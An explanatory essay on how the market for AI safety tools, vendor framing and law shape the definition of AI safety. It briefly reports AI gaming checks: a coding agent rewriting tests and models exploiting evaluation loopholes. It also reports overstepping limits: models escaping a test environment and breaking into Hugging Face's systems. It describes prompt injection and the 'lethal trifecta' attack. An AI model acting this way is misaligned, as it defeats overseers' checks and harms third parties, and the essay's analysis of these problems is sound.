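# How the market for AI safety tools shapes what counts as AI safety

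## What "AI safety", "AI security" and "safety tooling" mean

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Most people in the field would accept that definition but disagree about which harms it covers. Some include everything from biased hiring software to engineered pandemics, while others include only catastrophes like the latter. Companies sell software and services that test, filter and monitor AI systems, and venture investors fund those companies. Some people in both groups have argued that "safety" should mean the practical security problems that businesses face today. They made this argument most visibly in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Whether the market has changed what counts as AI safety is a factual question, but answering it requires defining the terms first.

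### Safety, wide and narrow

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name the two readings. Under the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation qualifies alongside work on rogue AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, either because people misuse an AI system or because the system acts against its operators' intent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception. They complain that many researchers would endorse it if asked, but talk and organise as if the Catastrophic Conception were true.

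Something similar happens in official documents. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines safety very broadly, covering harms that are deliberate or accidental, that affect one person or the whole world, and that are physical, psychological, social or economic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, likewise calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Yet the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. It attributes the change to consultation and a wish to complement other efforts, including a United Nations panel. So an agenda can shrink while the definition stays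 broad, and for reasons with no obvious link to sales. Anyone who blames the market for narrowing the field has to rule out such reasons.

### Security

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of the data and tools they can reach, from attackers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering deliberate attacks.

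They illustrate it with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to check whether noise has garbled anything. The checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new one, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Qi and colleagues make a related point about probability. A fault might occur by accident one time in a million, but an attacker who controls the route can trigger it every time. Engineers who worry about accidents therefore tend to estimate how often things go wrong, while those who worry about attackers plan for the worst case.

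The distinction between safety and security exists partly because English happens to have a word for each. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

Since 2025 governments have also used "AI security" to mean national-security risks from AI. Peter Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee about renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are safety problems by the test of direction, because in each a person uses an AI system to hurt somebody else and doesn't need to attack the system.

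### Safety tooling and who pays for it

Safety tooling means the products and services that companies sell to test, filter, monitor or audit AI systems. One common service is red teaming, which is testing a system by trying to make it fail. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks any that break a rule. Several early products targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward its user's email.

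The networking company Cisco, which also sells security products, has published its own definitions. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as helping systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". The framework then lists more concrete items. For security it has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. For safety it has 25 categories, mostly concerned with harmful content that a user might type or a model might produce. A filter can look for the items on such a list, but not for a general failure to align with human values. This is a reasonable way to build a product, but it is also one way that "AI safety" could come to mean whatever software can detect.

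Vendors sell the tooling rather than build the underlying models. Lakera, a Swiss start-up covered in Axios' 2023 article *Inside the startup market trying to capitalize on AI security*, offered something like a firewall for a model's inputs and outputs. Vendors' customers are the businesses and public bodies that use AI, such as the US Defense Department, a client of another early vendor, CalypsoAI. Venture investors buy shares in young companies and profit if those companies grow or a larger firm acquires them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable and expensive models. Philanthropic funders give grants and expect no financial return. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) noted that early AI safety research had drawn interest from philanthropies devoted to long-term existential risk and from leading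 AI companies. Regulators write and enforce binding rules. A government testing body may have no power to do this, and the UK government stated at the outset that its institute was not a regulator.

### Three cases

An "agent" in the table below is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running code or sending messages.

| Case | Safety, wide reading | Safety, catastrophic harm only | Security, defence against attackers |
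|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot leaks customer records | Yes | No | Yes, if someone extracted them on purpose |
| A model helps someone build a weapon | Yes | Yes, if the weapon could kill on a mass scale | Yes, if the user broke through a guardrail |
| An agent cheats on its task, with no attacker present | Yes, if the cheating could hurt someone | Only as a warning sign | No, on the usual definition |

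Suppose an outsider used prompt injection to get the customer records out of the chatbot. Lin and colleagues would classify this as a security failure, and on the wide reading of safety it would also be a safety failure, because the customers were harmed. If an ordinary bug showed one customer another's account instead, the customers would be no better off, but the UK government's definitions would make it only a safety failure, because they define security in terms of attacks by malicious actors.

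Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Whether such help is also a security failure depends on how the user got it. If the model simply answered the question, nobody attacked the model, but a government that uses "security" to mean national security would still call it a security failure.

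If the user had to trick the model past its guardrail, Qi and colleagues would call the trick a security failure in its own right. They argue that the guardrail is worth studying and protecting for its own sake, despite the familiar objection that the bomb-making advice people coax out of chatbots is too naive to be dangerous, because the same break in a more powerful model would matter more. Their argument establishes that the break is a security problem, but not how much harm it did in 2024, when they wrote. They concede that the hazard at the time was moderate.

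The definitions differ in how they apply to a cheating agent. A coding agent told to fix a program until it passes a test might rewrite the test instead. Nobody attacked the agent, so if intent is what separates safety from security, this is purely a safety problem. People who worry about catastrophe care about it too, as a small instance of a system pursuing something other than what its operators wanted. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in the evaluations meant to measure them, which means dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

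American officials have nonetheless put some of this behaviour under security. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, includes the risk that "uncompromised models" will game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives in ways that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three things that computer security traditionally protects. This would presumably cover an agent that deletes a customer's database to finish a job sooner, but not one that pads out a summary. On its website, NIST describes the same risk as harm to security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Researchers at Princeton University replied that an agent can be a security threat even without being misaligned, because the same agent often behaves differently when it repeats a task under identical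 conditions.

### Framing

Framing is the choice of which problem a word refers to, and it affects which remedy seems natural. If the owner of the agent that rewrote the test calls the event a security problem, the obvious fixes are to cut the agent's permissions, log its actions and isolate it from anything valuable, all of which the owner can buy or install. If the owner calls it a safety problem, someone will ask why training produced an agent that cheats and whether the developer should have released it, and only the developer can do much about either. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice between them changes who gets blamed and where the money goes.

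Qi and colleagues point out that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. They worry that legislation could exclude security in the same way if academics call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security without saying so, and policymakers who are used to separating the two leave it out.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that the borders of a field affect who works together, which research people take seriously and which researchers they treat as experts. They criticise the catastrophic framing for sidelining bias and privacy. *AI Safety* (2024), a critical essay, suggests that visible harms may get more attention, since a disadvantage built into a system may be discovered only if the user notices it and complains. A security vendor's framing is one of several, each with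 its supporters.

However, a change of vocabulary does not necessarily mean a change in the work. Dean and colleagues advise against taking names like "AI safety" too seriously, and treat them as metaphors for what each group of researchers thinks it contributes. NIST put "security" in the title of its notice but still asked about misaligned models. It is therefore useful to reserve "narrowing" for an actual fall in the range of problems that practitioners study or treat as safety, and not to use it for a change of vocabulary alone.

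### The claims and the evidence they need

The suspicion that the market has bent AI safety to its own purposes contains three separate claims:

- **Commercial actors promoted a security framing.** Public statements, letters to legislators, marketing and lobbying records can establish this.
- **That promotion changed laws or official priorities.** This takes the text before and after, the reasons that officials gave, and some account of who else was pushing the same way.
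- **Commercial demand narrows what practitioners work on.** Public statements are of little use for this. The evidence has to come from what people study, build and get hired to do, compared over time or with people outside the market.

A vendor can campaign hard for a framing without changing any law. Demand can also lead researchers to work on problems whose solutions will sell, even if nobody has campaigned for that.

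For any particular actor, we can ask whether it had a stake, whether it acted, and whether the outcome would have differed without it. Suppose a company selling prompt-injection filters writes to a state senator, asking that a bill concentrate on attacks against deployed products, and the senator amends the bill accordingly. The company had a stake, since the amended bill would probably bring it customers, and it acted by sending the letter. But if the governor had already threatened to veto the earlier text, and universities and frontier developers had asked for the same amendment, the bill might well have changed without the letter. The last question is by far the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company hadn't written.

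People who warn of catastrophe face the same questions. A research group whose donors care about human extinction benefits if the subject stays prominent. A company that evaluates frontier models would gain from a law requiring evaluations, and a frontier developer may gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

None of this makes anyone's argument false. Whether prompt injection costs companies money this year depends on what attackers have done to them, even if nobody sells a filter. Whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen depends on the model and the novice, regardless of who pays the researcher studying the question.

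A speaker's stake affects how far to take their word. If other people can check each step of an argument, they can ignore the speaker's finances. But when a vendor publishes a figure for attacks on its own customers and keeps the data private, readers have to trust the vendor, and its stake is a good reason to want a second source. Selection is harder to catch. Someone with a product to sell can say only true things and still give a one-sided picture by discussing the dangers the product addresses and leaving out the rest. A charity with a cause can do the same. Checking each statement for accuracy won't reveal the omission, so readers have to look for the dangers that nobody in the conversation has a reason to mention.

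## What the market sells, and which risks have no buyer

A business that puts a chatbot on its website usually rents the underlying model from a frontier developer and cannot retrain it. It can still check the chatbot's inputs and outputs, limit what the chatbot can access, and hire someone to try to break the system before launch. Most safety tooling does one of these jobs. NSS Labs, which tests security products, describes those it evaluates as working "externally to the underlying AI model".

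### What the products do for a customer

Guardrails are the most crowded part of the market. They block forbidden inputs and outputs, and can also redact sensitive data and flag breaches of company policy. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who maintains a catalogue of these products with Sounil Yu, compares them to older tools such as firewalls that screen traffic to websites and software that stops confidential files from leaving a company. The customer still has to decide what a guardrail should block. Zeltser cites the security writer Frank Wang, who thinks the industry hasn't yet worked out which guardrails to enforce or how much autonomy to allow an internal agent.

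Monitoring products find the agents and models running inside a company, then watch and record what they do. Many customers' needs are fairly basic. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many businesses still could not see how their employees were using AI.

An agent that books travel or updates a database needs credentials, as an employee does. Identity products issue those credentials, limit what each one gives access to, and cancel them when the agent misbehaves. Cancelling is harder if the agent has already handed part of its task to another agent, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask vendors what happens in that case.

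Model scanners inspect model files for tampering and keep an inventory of which models run where. They help companies that download models in roughly the way virus scanners help people who download programs. Red-teaming services give the customer a report on weaknesses, and vendors often sell the test together with the fix. For example, Cisco's AI Defense checks a model against more than 200 subcategories of threat, then generates guardrails for the problems it finds, according to its data sheet.

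The Agent Security Index, an online directory of tools for securing agents, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026. The "gateways" it lists control an agent's connections to outside tools, many of which use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

| Category | What the customer gets | Tools listed |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime security and posture | An inventory of the company's agents, with monitoring and enforcement while they run | 23 |
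| Guardrails | A filter for injected instructions, data leaks and unsafe output | 17 |
| Gateways and scanners | Control over which outside tools an agent can reach, and checks on those tools | 17 |
| Red teaming and evaluation | A report on weaknesses, from deliberate attacks | 16 |
| Agent identity | Separate, limited permissions for each agent | 16 |
| Audit and observability | A step-by-step log of what agents did | 13 |

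The organisation that uses the AI generally pays for the tools, and guides to this market address that organisation's security leaders. Of the 102 tools, 42 are open source and free to license. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also offer guardrails as cloud services, so a customer may get them from a company that already hosts its software.

In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects model scanning to become a feature of larger security platforms. He thinks separate products for detecting prompt injection are "on borrowed time". He expects the products that last to be those that control what an agent may do while it is running, and on whose behalf.

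Care helped define the market for fraud-prevention software earlier in his career, and he sees a resemblance to the market for AI safety tools. Fraud fell between the payments team, the risk team and the IT department, and nobody owned the budget for it. He now advises founders raising money to show investors a buyer with a budget line and a measurable outcome. This is sensible advice for a start-up, but it steers products away from dangers that fall on no particular department, or on nobody inside the company, however serious those dangers are.

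### Where the products cluster

*The AI Defense Matrix*, which Zeltser and Yu published in May 2026, offers a way to see which jobs attract products. It is a grid whose eight rows are things a business may need to defend: the platforms that run AI, the tools that coordinate agents, AI-generated code, the gateways that carry AI traffic, the models, their training data, the data they handle while running, and the identities of agents. The six columns are the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The cell for agent identities and "respond", for example, includes revoking an agent's credentials and quarantining the agent.

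Their AI Defense Matrix Catalog places products on the grid. By July 2026 it held 239, and Zeltser found them very unevenly spread over the 48 cells. Almost half are in one cell, the protection of runtime data (prompts, the documents a model retrieves, and the memory an agent keeps between tasks). More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products help customers respond to an incident involving AI, and two help them recover.

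Those figures count products, but Zeltser also counts coverage claims, which are much more numerous because a product can claim several cells. Only 16 products claim just one. There are 312 claims under "protect", 302 under "detect" and 202 under "identify". By row, there are 244 for runtime data, 212 for the tools that coordinate agents, 142 for agent identities and 116 for models. About a third of all claims are outside the product's central purpose, so the crowded cells are probably a little less crowded than they look.

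The Agent Security Index is more recent, but it lists only tools for agents, so its total can't update the 239. It shows the same leaning, since none of its six categories is for responding to incidents or recovering from them, though individual products may help with both.

Zeltser explains the imbalance with an idea that Yu developed for ordinary cybersecurity. Technology can do much of the work of identifying and protecting assets, but responding and recovering depend more on people, so there is less to sell as software. Governing also depends mostly on human judgement. RockCyber's *The AI security recovery gap your stack is hiding* (2026) attributes the imbalance to access. An outside vendor can filter prompts or scan a model without knowing how the customer's systems work, and can sell the same product to a thousand companies. To undo damage, it would have to get into those systems and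 restore their contents, and every company's systems are different.

RockCyber illustrates this with an agent that sends forty emails, proposes a software change and updates customer records. Restoring the agent to its state ninety minutes earlier does not remove the emails from the recipients' inboxes. No single product can reverse everything, because no vendor controls all the systems the agent reached. The two recovery products in the Catalog each address part of the problem. Hirundo removes unwanted data from a trained model, and Rubrik Agent Cloud reverses some agents' actions. RockCyber concludes that companies must mostly build recovery for themselves. It is a consultancy that sells help with this, which is a reason to check its argument, but the email example is easy to verify.

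Part of the emptiness also comes from what the Catalog counts. Zeltser and Yu give an asset its own row only if defending it takes something specific to AI. Yet they mark some of the response and recovery cells "generic", such as those for restoring a platform or switching to a backup network. The Catalog leaves out general-purpose tools, even when a vendor labels them as AI, and the governance platforms that companies use for all kinds of risk. A company with good backups may therefore be better prepared than the figure of two products suggests.

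### Risks that have no place on the grid

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its operators intend. The Catalog can't show whether the market neglects alignment, because its grid is built from security functions. The grid pairs each asset a business must defend with what a defender can do for it. A developer who worries that training has given a model the wrong aims has a different problem, because the model itself is the source of the danger.

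Zeltser and Yu's grid includes products that monitor agents' behaviour or detect anomalies, either of which might catch an agent doing something its owner never wanted. But it has no row for a model's aims and no column for changing how a developer trains it. The Catalog could therefore omit tools for that purpose even if many companies sold them, so their absence doesn't show that no company does. Developers also do alignment work themselves, without buying a product that anyone could list.

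The matrix may well change. Zeltser says that he and Yu are not certain they grouped the eight kinds of asset correctly, and they have surveyed security leaders about it. *Making Sense of Security for AI* describes a newer version that renames two of the rows and widens the scope for AI traffic. These changes improve a security grid, but to measure gaps in alignment tools, someone would have to start with a list of ways that models go wrong and look for products or in-house work addressing each.

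Vendors do sell tools against misbehaving AI. Alspach reports that unwanted behaviour by AI was a major focus of new products in 2026, after a series of disclosures about "rogue" agents, and that vendors released tools for intervening when agents misbehave. A company whose agent might delete its records has good reason to buy one.

### Why some risks have no buyer

Some safety tools are missing from the market because they are hard to build. Many companies would like a tool that reverses whatever their agents did overnight, for example, but engineers have trouble building one. Other tools would be useful and could be built, but are missing because no company would gain enough from them to pay.

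Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. According to RockCyber, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation in July 2026 escaped their test environment and, without being directed to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but then had to reconstruct what had happened in every system the models had touched. It had reported the matter to the police before anyone knew that the intruder was a model trying to pass a test. Hugging Face bore much of the cost of a test that OpenAI was running.

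Harms far short of catastrophe can also be externalities. If hiring software unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant misses out on a job and the employer may never notice. Unless the law or bad publicity penalizes the employer, it has little financial reason to pay for a test that would find the fault. Advocates of work on bias and on catastrophe can therefore both complain that buyers often have little reason to pay to prevent harm to others.

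Whether a risk has a buyer depends on whether a firm expects to save more by reducing it than the tool costs. In an example with illustrative figures, a firm faces a 5% chance each year of a data leak that would cost it $2 million, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. A vendor offers a tool that costs $60,000 a year and cuts the risk by 80%. The firm buys the tool because it saves an expected $80,000 a year, which is $20,000 more than it costs.

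Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost society $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $50 million. A tool that halves the risk would save society $25 million in expectation, so it is well worth a price of $10 million. But the developer can lose at most the $5 billion it is worth, because beyond that point it is bankrupt and the victims go unpaid. Its own expected loss is only $500,000. The tool would save it $250,000 in expectation, far less than the price, so the developer does not buy it.

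Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this situation in general. A party is judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to pay in full for the harm it causes. Even if a court would hold it liable for all of the harm, it has too little reason to take care, because it ignores the part it could never pay for. For the same reason, a company gains little from buying liability insurance against a debt it would never have to pay. A law requiring insurance might help, but only if an insurer would cover a loss that large and charge careful developers less.

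Shavell also found that the problem is milder if companies are liable only for negligence. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so care removes its whole liability instead of a fraction. In the example, if a court would count buying the tool as proper care, buying it would save the developer the full $500,000 instead of $250,000. That saving is still far below the tool's price of $10 million.

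A much larger developer would buy the tool. Suppose it is worth $1.75 trillion and the same disaster would ruin it, because customers would leave, regulators would shut it down and lawsuits would take what remained. Its expected loss is $175 million, so halving the risk saves it $87.5 million, well above the tool's $10 million price.

The reversal assumes that the developer has far more to lose and expects to lose all of it. Since the tool removes a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, it pays for itself if the developer stands to lose more than $200 billion, or about 11% of its value. A developer would not buy the tool if it expected to survive the scandal with a 5% fall in its share price, or if it expected nobody to trace the disaster back to its model. If its managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, the tool would appear to save only $8.75 million, so they would decline it even though they thought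 the disaster would ruin the company.

The judgment-proof problem also applies to large developers. If a disaster would cost society $50 trillion, a tool that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion to society but only $87.5 million to the developer. The developer would turn down the tool at a price of $200 million, even though the benefit to society would be more than twelve times that.

A very large developer may have good commercial reasons to pay to prevent a catastrophe. However, it might spend the money on its own researchers, and then little of this demand would show up in the outside market.

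### How incentives pass along the supply chain

In practice, a developer trains a model and other businesses adapt it and sell products built on it, so no single company decides how safe the final system is. The examples so far have left out this arrangement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models it for ordinary harms, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not for catastrophic risk.

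The players are one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may also give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then suffers the bad publicity or the fine. The provider is not liable and its own reputation does not suffer. The players move in this order:

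1. The provider chooses how much to invest in making the model safe.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to add for its own version.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it has a reason to care about safety because an agency will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

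In a simplified version of the model, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/*s*, where *s* is the total amount of useful safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much imperfect training costs the agency. The total is *s* = *k* + √*n*, where *k* is the agency's own training data and *n* is the provider's. The formula uses the square root of *n* because general-purpose data is less useful to an agency than data from its own business. Tsoy allows other powers in both formulas.

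Each agency adds data until the next piece would cost more than it saves. That point sets its target for total safety, *s*, and the agency adds only enough to bring what the provider has supplied up to the target. If the provider supplies more, the agencies supply that much less, and total safety doesn't change unless the provider alone exceeds the target.

The target is generally higher than the one that would maximise the whole industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry doesn't, because those customers have only moved from one agency to another. Tsoy's formulas give a target about 83% above the level that maximises joint profit when eight agencies sell fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

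This comparison counts only industry profit and leaves out customers, who benefit when costs fall, so it doesn't show that competition makes AI too safe. Once we include what customers gain from buying the service, the same eight agencies are only about 1% above the best level, and five agencies would be about 3% below it. Tsoy then adds the harm that accidents do to customers, which both measures omit. This can move the best level either way, because safety training makes each sale less harmful but also makes the service cheaper, so the agencies sell more of it. Adding competitors doesn't always help either, because each new agency takes a share of the profits, and the others then have less reason to spend on safety.

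The provider may invest too little because it pays for the training up front and gets back only part of its value. Suppose again that there are eight agencies, and that a unit of training data costs $1,000 whoever collects it. If the provider collects 16 units, it spends $16,000 and saves each agency from collecting 4 units (the square root of 16), so the agencies together save $32,000. The industry as a whole gains $16,000, the most it can gain from any amount of data. But if bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, it receives $16,000 and only breaks even. It does better by collecting 4 units, because it then spends $4,000 and receives half of the agencies' $16,000 savings, for a profit of $4,000. The industry's gain falls to $12,000.

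The agencies would jointly pay for the missing 12 units, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The example assumes that agencies pay by subscription. If they pay by usage, the provider recovers even less and invests less. But the provider's work helps every agency at once, so with enough agencies the provider may invest so much that they add nothing themselves. Tsoy therefore says only that the provider *may* underinvest.

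Tsoy then asks what a regulator could change.

| Intervention | Effect on safety investment | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for each agency's chatbot | Rises if the minimum exceeds the agencies' target; otherwise no change | Agencies may give up the chatbot if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety level for the provider's model, with audits | Provider invests more; agencies may cut back, but total safety does not fall | Provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
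| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits, perhaps slower adoption |
| Subsidies | Rises, if the money goes to whichever side is doing the investing that counts | The regulator needs the funds |
| Moving existing liability from agencies to the provider | No change | Provider charges higher fees to cover it |

The row on audits is less discouraging than it may look, because a moderate minimum for the provider saves the industry money while the agencies are still adding to the provider's safety work. Total safety stays the same, but one company does work that eight would otherwise repeat.

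The row on liability holds only if everyone can pay the damages they owe. A provider can raise its fees to cover a few lawsuits, but it has no reason to raise them for a disaster if it would go bankrupt before compensating the victims. In the model, adding new liability, rather than shifting it between parties, can raise or lower safety investment because the provider and the agencies have more to gain from avoiding accidents but less profit to spend on avoiding them.

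Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect, that the firms are alike, and that neither the savings from AI nor the costs of poor training are large enough to upend the industry. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which has a single downstream firm, found that weak safety regulation could backfire by lowering investment. Tsoy's model doesn't have that effect, a difference Tsoy attributes to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Legislators would need data to tell which set of assumptions is closer to the real market.

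### Demand that comes from law

A law can create a buyer by requiring the purchase. Illinois did this for audits when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits begin in 2028. The $5 billion developer in the example above had no financial reason to pay for protection against a disaster larger than itself. If a law like this covers the developer, it must pay an auditor regardless of how likely it thinks such a disaster is.

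New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates demand less directly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). They can only report incidents they notice, so they have a new reason to pay for monitoring and for people who can investigate quickly. But they could meet the requirement with their own staff and buy nothing from vendors. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold. Avoiding that fine would not by itself justify buying a $10 million tool.

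Tsoy's result about audits probably doesn't apply to catastrophic risks. In Tsoy's model, agencies cut their own spending when the provider does more. But a travel agency spends nothing on preventing an AI system from helping someone make a weapon, so it has nothing to cut, and any work the law requires of the provider should add to the total.

How much a required audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. A company that buys a guardrail wants fewer leaks and suffers if the guardrail fails, but a company that buys an audit only because it must would be content with the cheapest one that satisfies the law. If the auditor has to test whether safeguards work, the developer has a reason to buy or build better ones, but if the auditor only has to confirm that the right documents exist, developers will pay for documents instead.

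## The argument for putting present harms first

A law about AI can create customers for safety tools and impose costs on companies that venture investors own. The companies selling those tools and the investors therefore both have reasons to argue in public about what safety should mean. Two clear examples appeared in the summer of 2024 on channels run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

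On 19 June the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of its partners, Anjney Midha, who opposed the California bill. Midha asked regulators to target misuses instead of models, "to prioritize AI security over safety", and to accelerate open source, meaning software and models that anyone may download and change. On 2 August, in the podcast episode *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (Webster and Midha, 2024), Midha interviewed Ian Webster, the head of Promptfoo, which sells software that red-teams AI applications. Webster hoped to move the conversation from existential threats to "the here and now".

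### An investor's own channel

An investor that owns a channel chooses the guest and the interviewer and controls the editing, and no outside editor asks who would gain from what the guest proposes. Because a16z had recently invested in Promptfoo, it stood to profit if more companies red-teamed their chatbots.

The web page for the Webster episode gives both men's job titles and mentions that they worked together at Discord, a chat platform, but it does not mention a16z's stake in Promptfoo. A long legal notice at the bottom says that some information may come from companies in the firm's portfolio, and links to a list of investments. The same notice appears under Midha's interview, which never mentions Promptfoo, so readers can't tell from it that Webster runs one of the firm's companies. They would have to suspect this already and look for Promptfoo in the list.

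Midha's general interest was easier to see, because he said that start-ups and investors felt "blindsided" by the bill. But he also praised Mistral, a French developer of open models, and the interview does not mention that a16z had invested in it. His colleague Martin Casado later wrote *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (Casado, 2024) for Fortune, which a16z doesn't own. Fortune stated his position at the firm above the article.

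Webster returned to the podcast in December 2025 for *Why social engineering now works on machines* (Webster and de la Garza), this time to talk about agents. AI + a16z's episode notes describe software that holds 30,000 conversations with a customer's system to try to get past its guardrails. They also describe a "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. A support agent that reads strangers' emails, can open customer files and can send messages has all three, so a stranger might get the files by emailing a request for them. That attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

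The notes mention large companies that pay Webster to attack their systems, but not law, catastrophic risk or a16z's stake. Promptfoo's *Restoring Trust in AI* (2025) summarises a similar message about business security that he gave that month in a series run by another investment firm, Insight Partners. The practical advice had changed little since 2024, but the publicity no longer included the contrast with existential threats. One plausible reason is that SB 1047 was no longer at issue.

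### Four premises and two conclusions

Neither Webster nor Midha set out a formal argument, but their remarks fit together as one with four premises:

1. People can observe present harms and test for them.
2. Catastrophic scenarios lack evidence.
3. Attention is scarce, so attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of present harms.
4. Only a few laboratories have red teams, and everyone else struggles to find their own systems' faults.

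Webster supplied the first and the last. He estimated that "five big AI labs" had specialised red teams while "the rest of us are left in the dark". Midha supplied the other two, calling the safety concerns behind the bill "entirely non-existent" and "a complete distraction at the moment".

Webster concluded that every developer and company needs open-source tools for finding safety problems, while Midha concluded that the law should govern applications and malicious users, with "zero liability at the model layer". The podcast's introduction presents both as lessons from their experience, which makes them sound like a single position.

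The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a government could pay for free testing tools for every business and still require developers to test their models before release. Suppose a hospital builds an assistant on a rented model and tests it with free software. The hospital finds that the assistant reveals patients' names when asked in a certain way, and fixes this with a filter. It also finds that the assistant gives wrong doses in one language because of how the developer trained the model. The hospital can stop using the assistant in that language, but only the developer can retrain the model. If more businesses had better tools, they would find more faults that come from training, and the hospital might reasonably want a law that makes the developer deal with them.

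Midha gave separate reasons for not regulating models. He argued that a threshold based on computing power would soon go out of date, that nobody can prove a model harmless, and that blaming a developer for what others do with its model is like blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that the driver has modified. The comparison is partly fair, but carmakers must meet safety standards and are responsible for defects in the cars they built. The comparison also doesn't settle which faults in an AI product are defects in the model. None of these reasons depends on whether a harm is present or future. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics could agree with Midha that a computing threshold is a clumsy rule.

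"Security first" can also mean protecting frontier AI companies against theft and tampering. In *Why Security Comes First*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, ranks security in this sense as the top priority in AI policy. That puts the burden on the developers Midha wanted to exempt from liability.

### What makes present harms attractive to work on

The best practical argument for putting present harms first is that people who work on them get feedback. An engineer who blocks an injected instruction can run the attack again and see whether the fix worked. Someone designing safeguards for a system that nobody has built can't do that, and may spend years on a problem that never takes the expected form. Present harms also have victims who need help now.

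But some present harms are much easier to detect than others. A red-teaming tool can record a leaked password as soon as it appears. Checking whether hiring software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men requires data on many applicants and a judgment about what counts as qualified. In the published excerpt, Webster moves from "the harms and the safety and security issues" seen in the wild to "practical security considerations" one sentence later, which are the part of present harms that his company tests for.

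The public worries about a different set of harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs, strained relationships and damage to mental health. They also report that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation. This supports the "here and now" framing as a way to get people's attention, but it isn't evidence about which dangers are largest. A filter for injected instructions would also do nothing about the nearby harms in those messages.

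### Whether catastrophic scenarios still lack evidence

In 2024 Midha had some grounds for the second premise. He described models as neutral tools, "no different than databases", and thought it "highly unlikely" that they would go rogue. He accepted that they might help attackers work faster and at greater scale, but said the kinds of attack would stay the same. Findings from 2026 are relevant to each of these claims.

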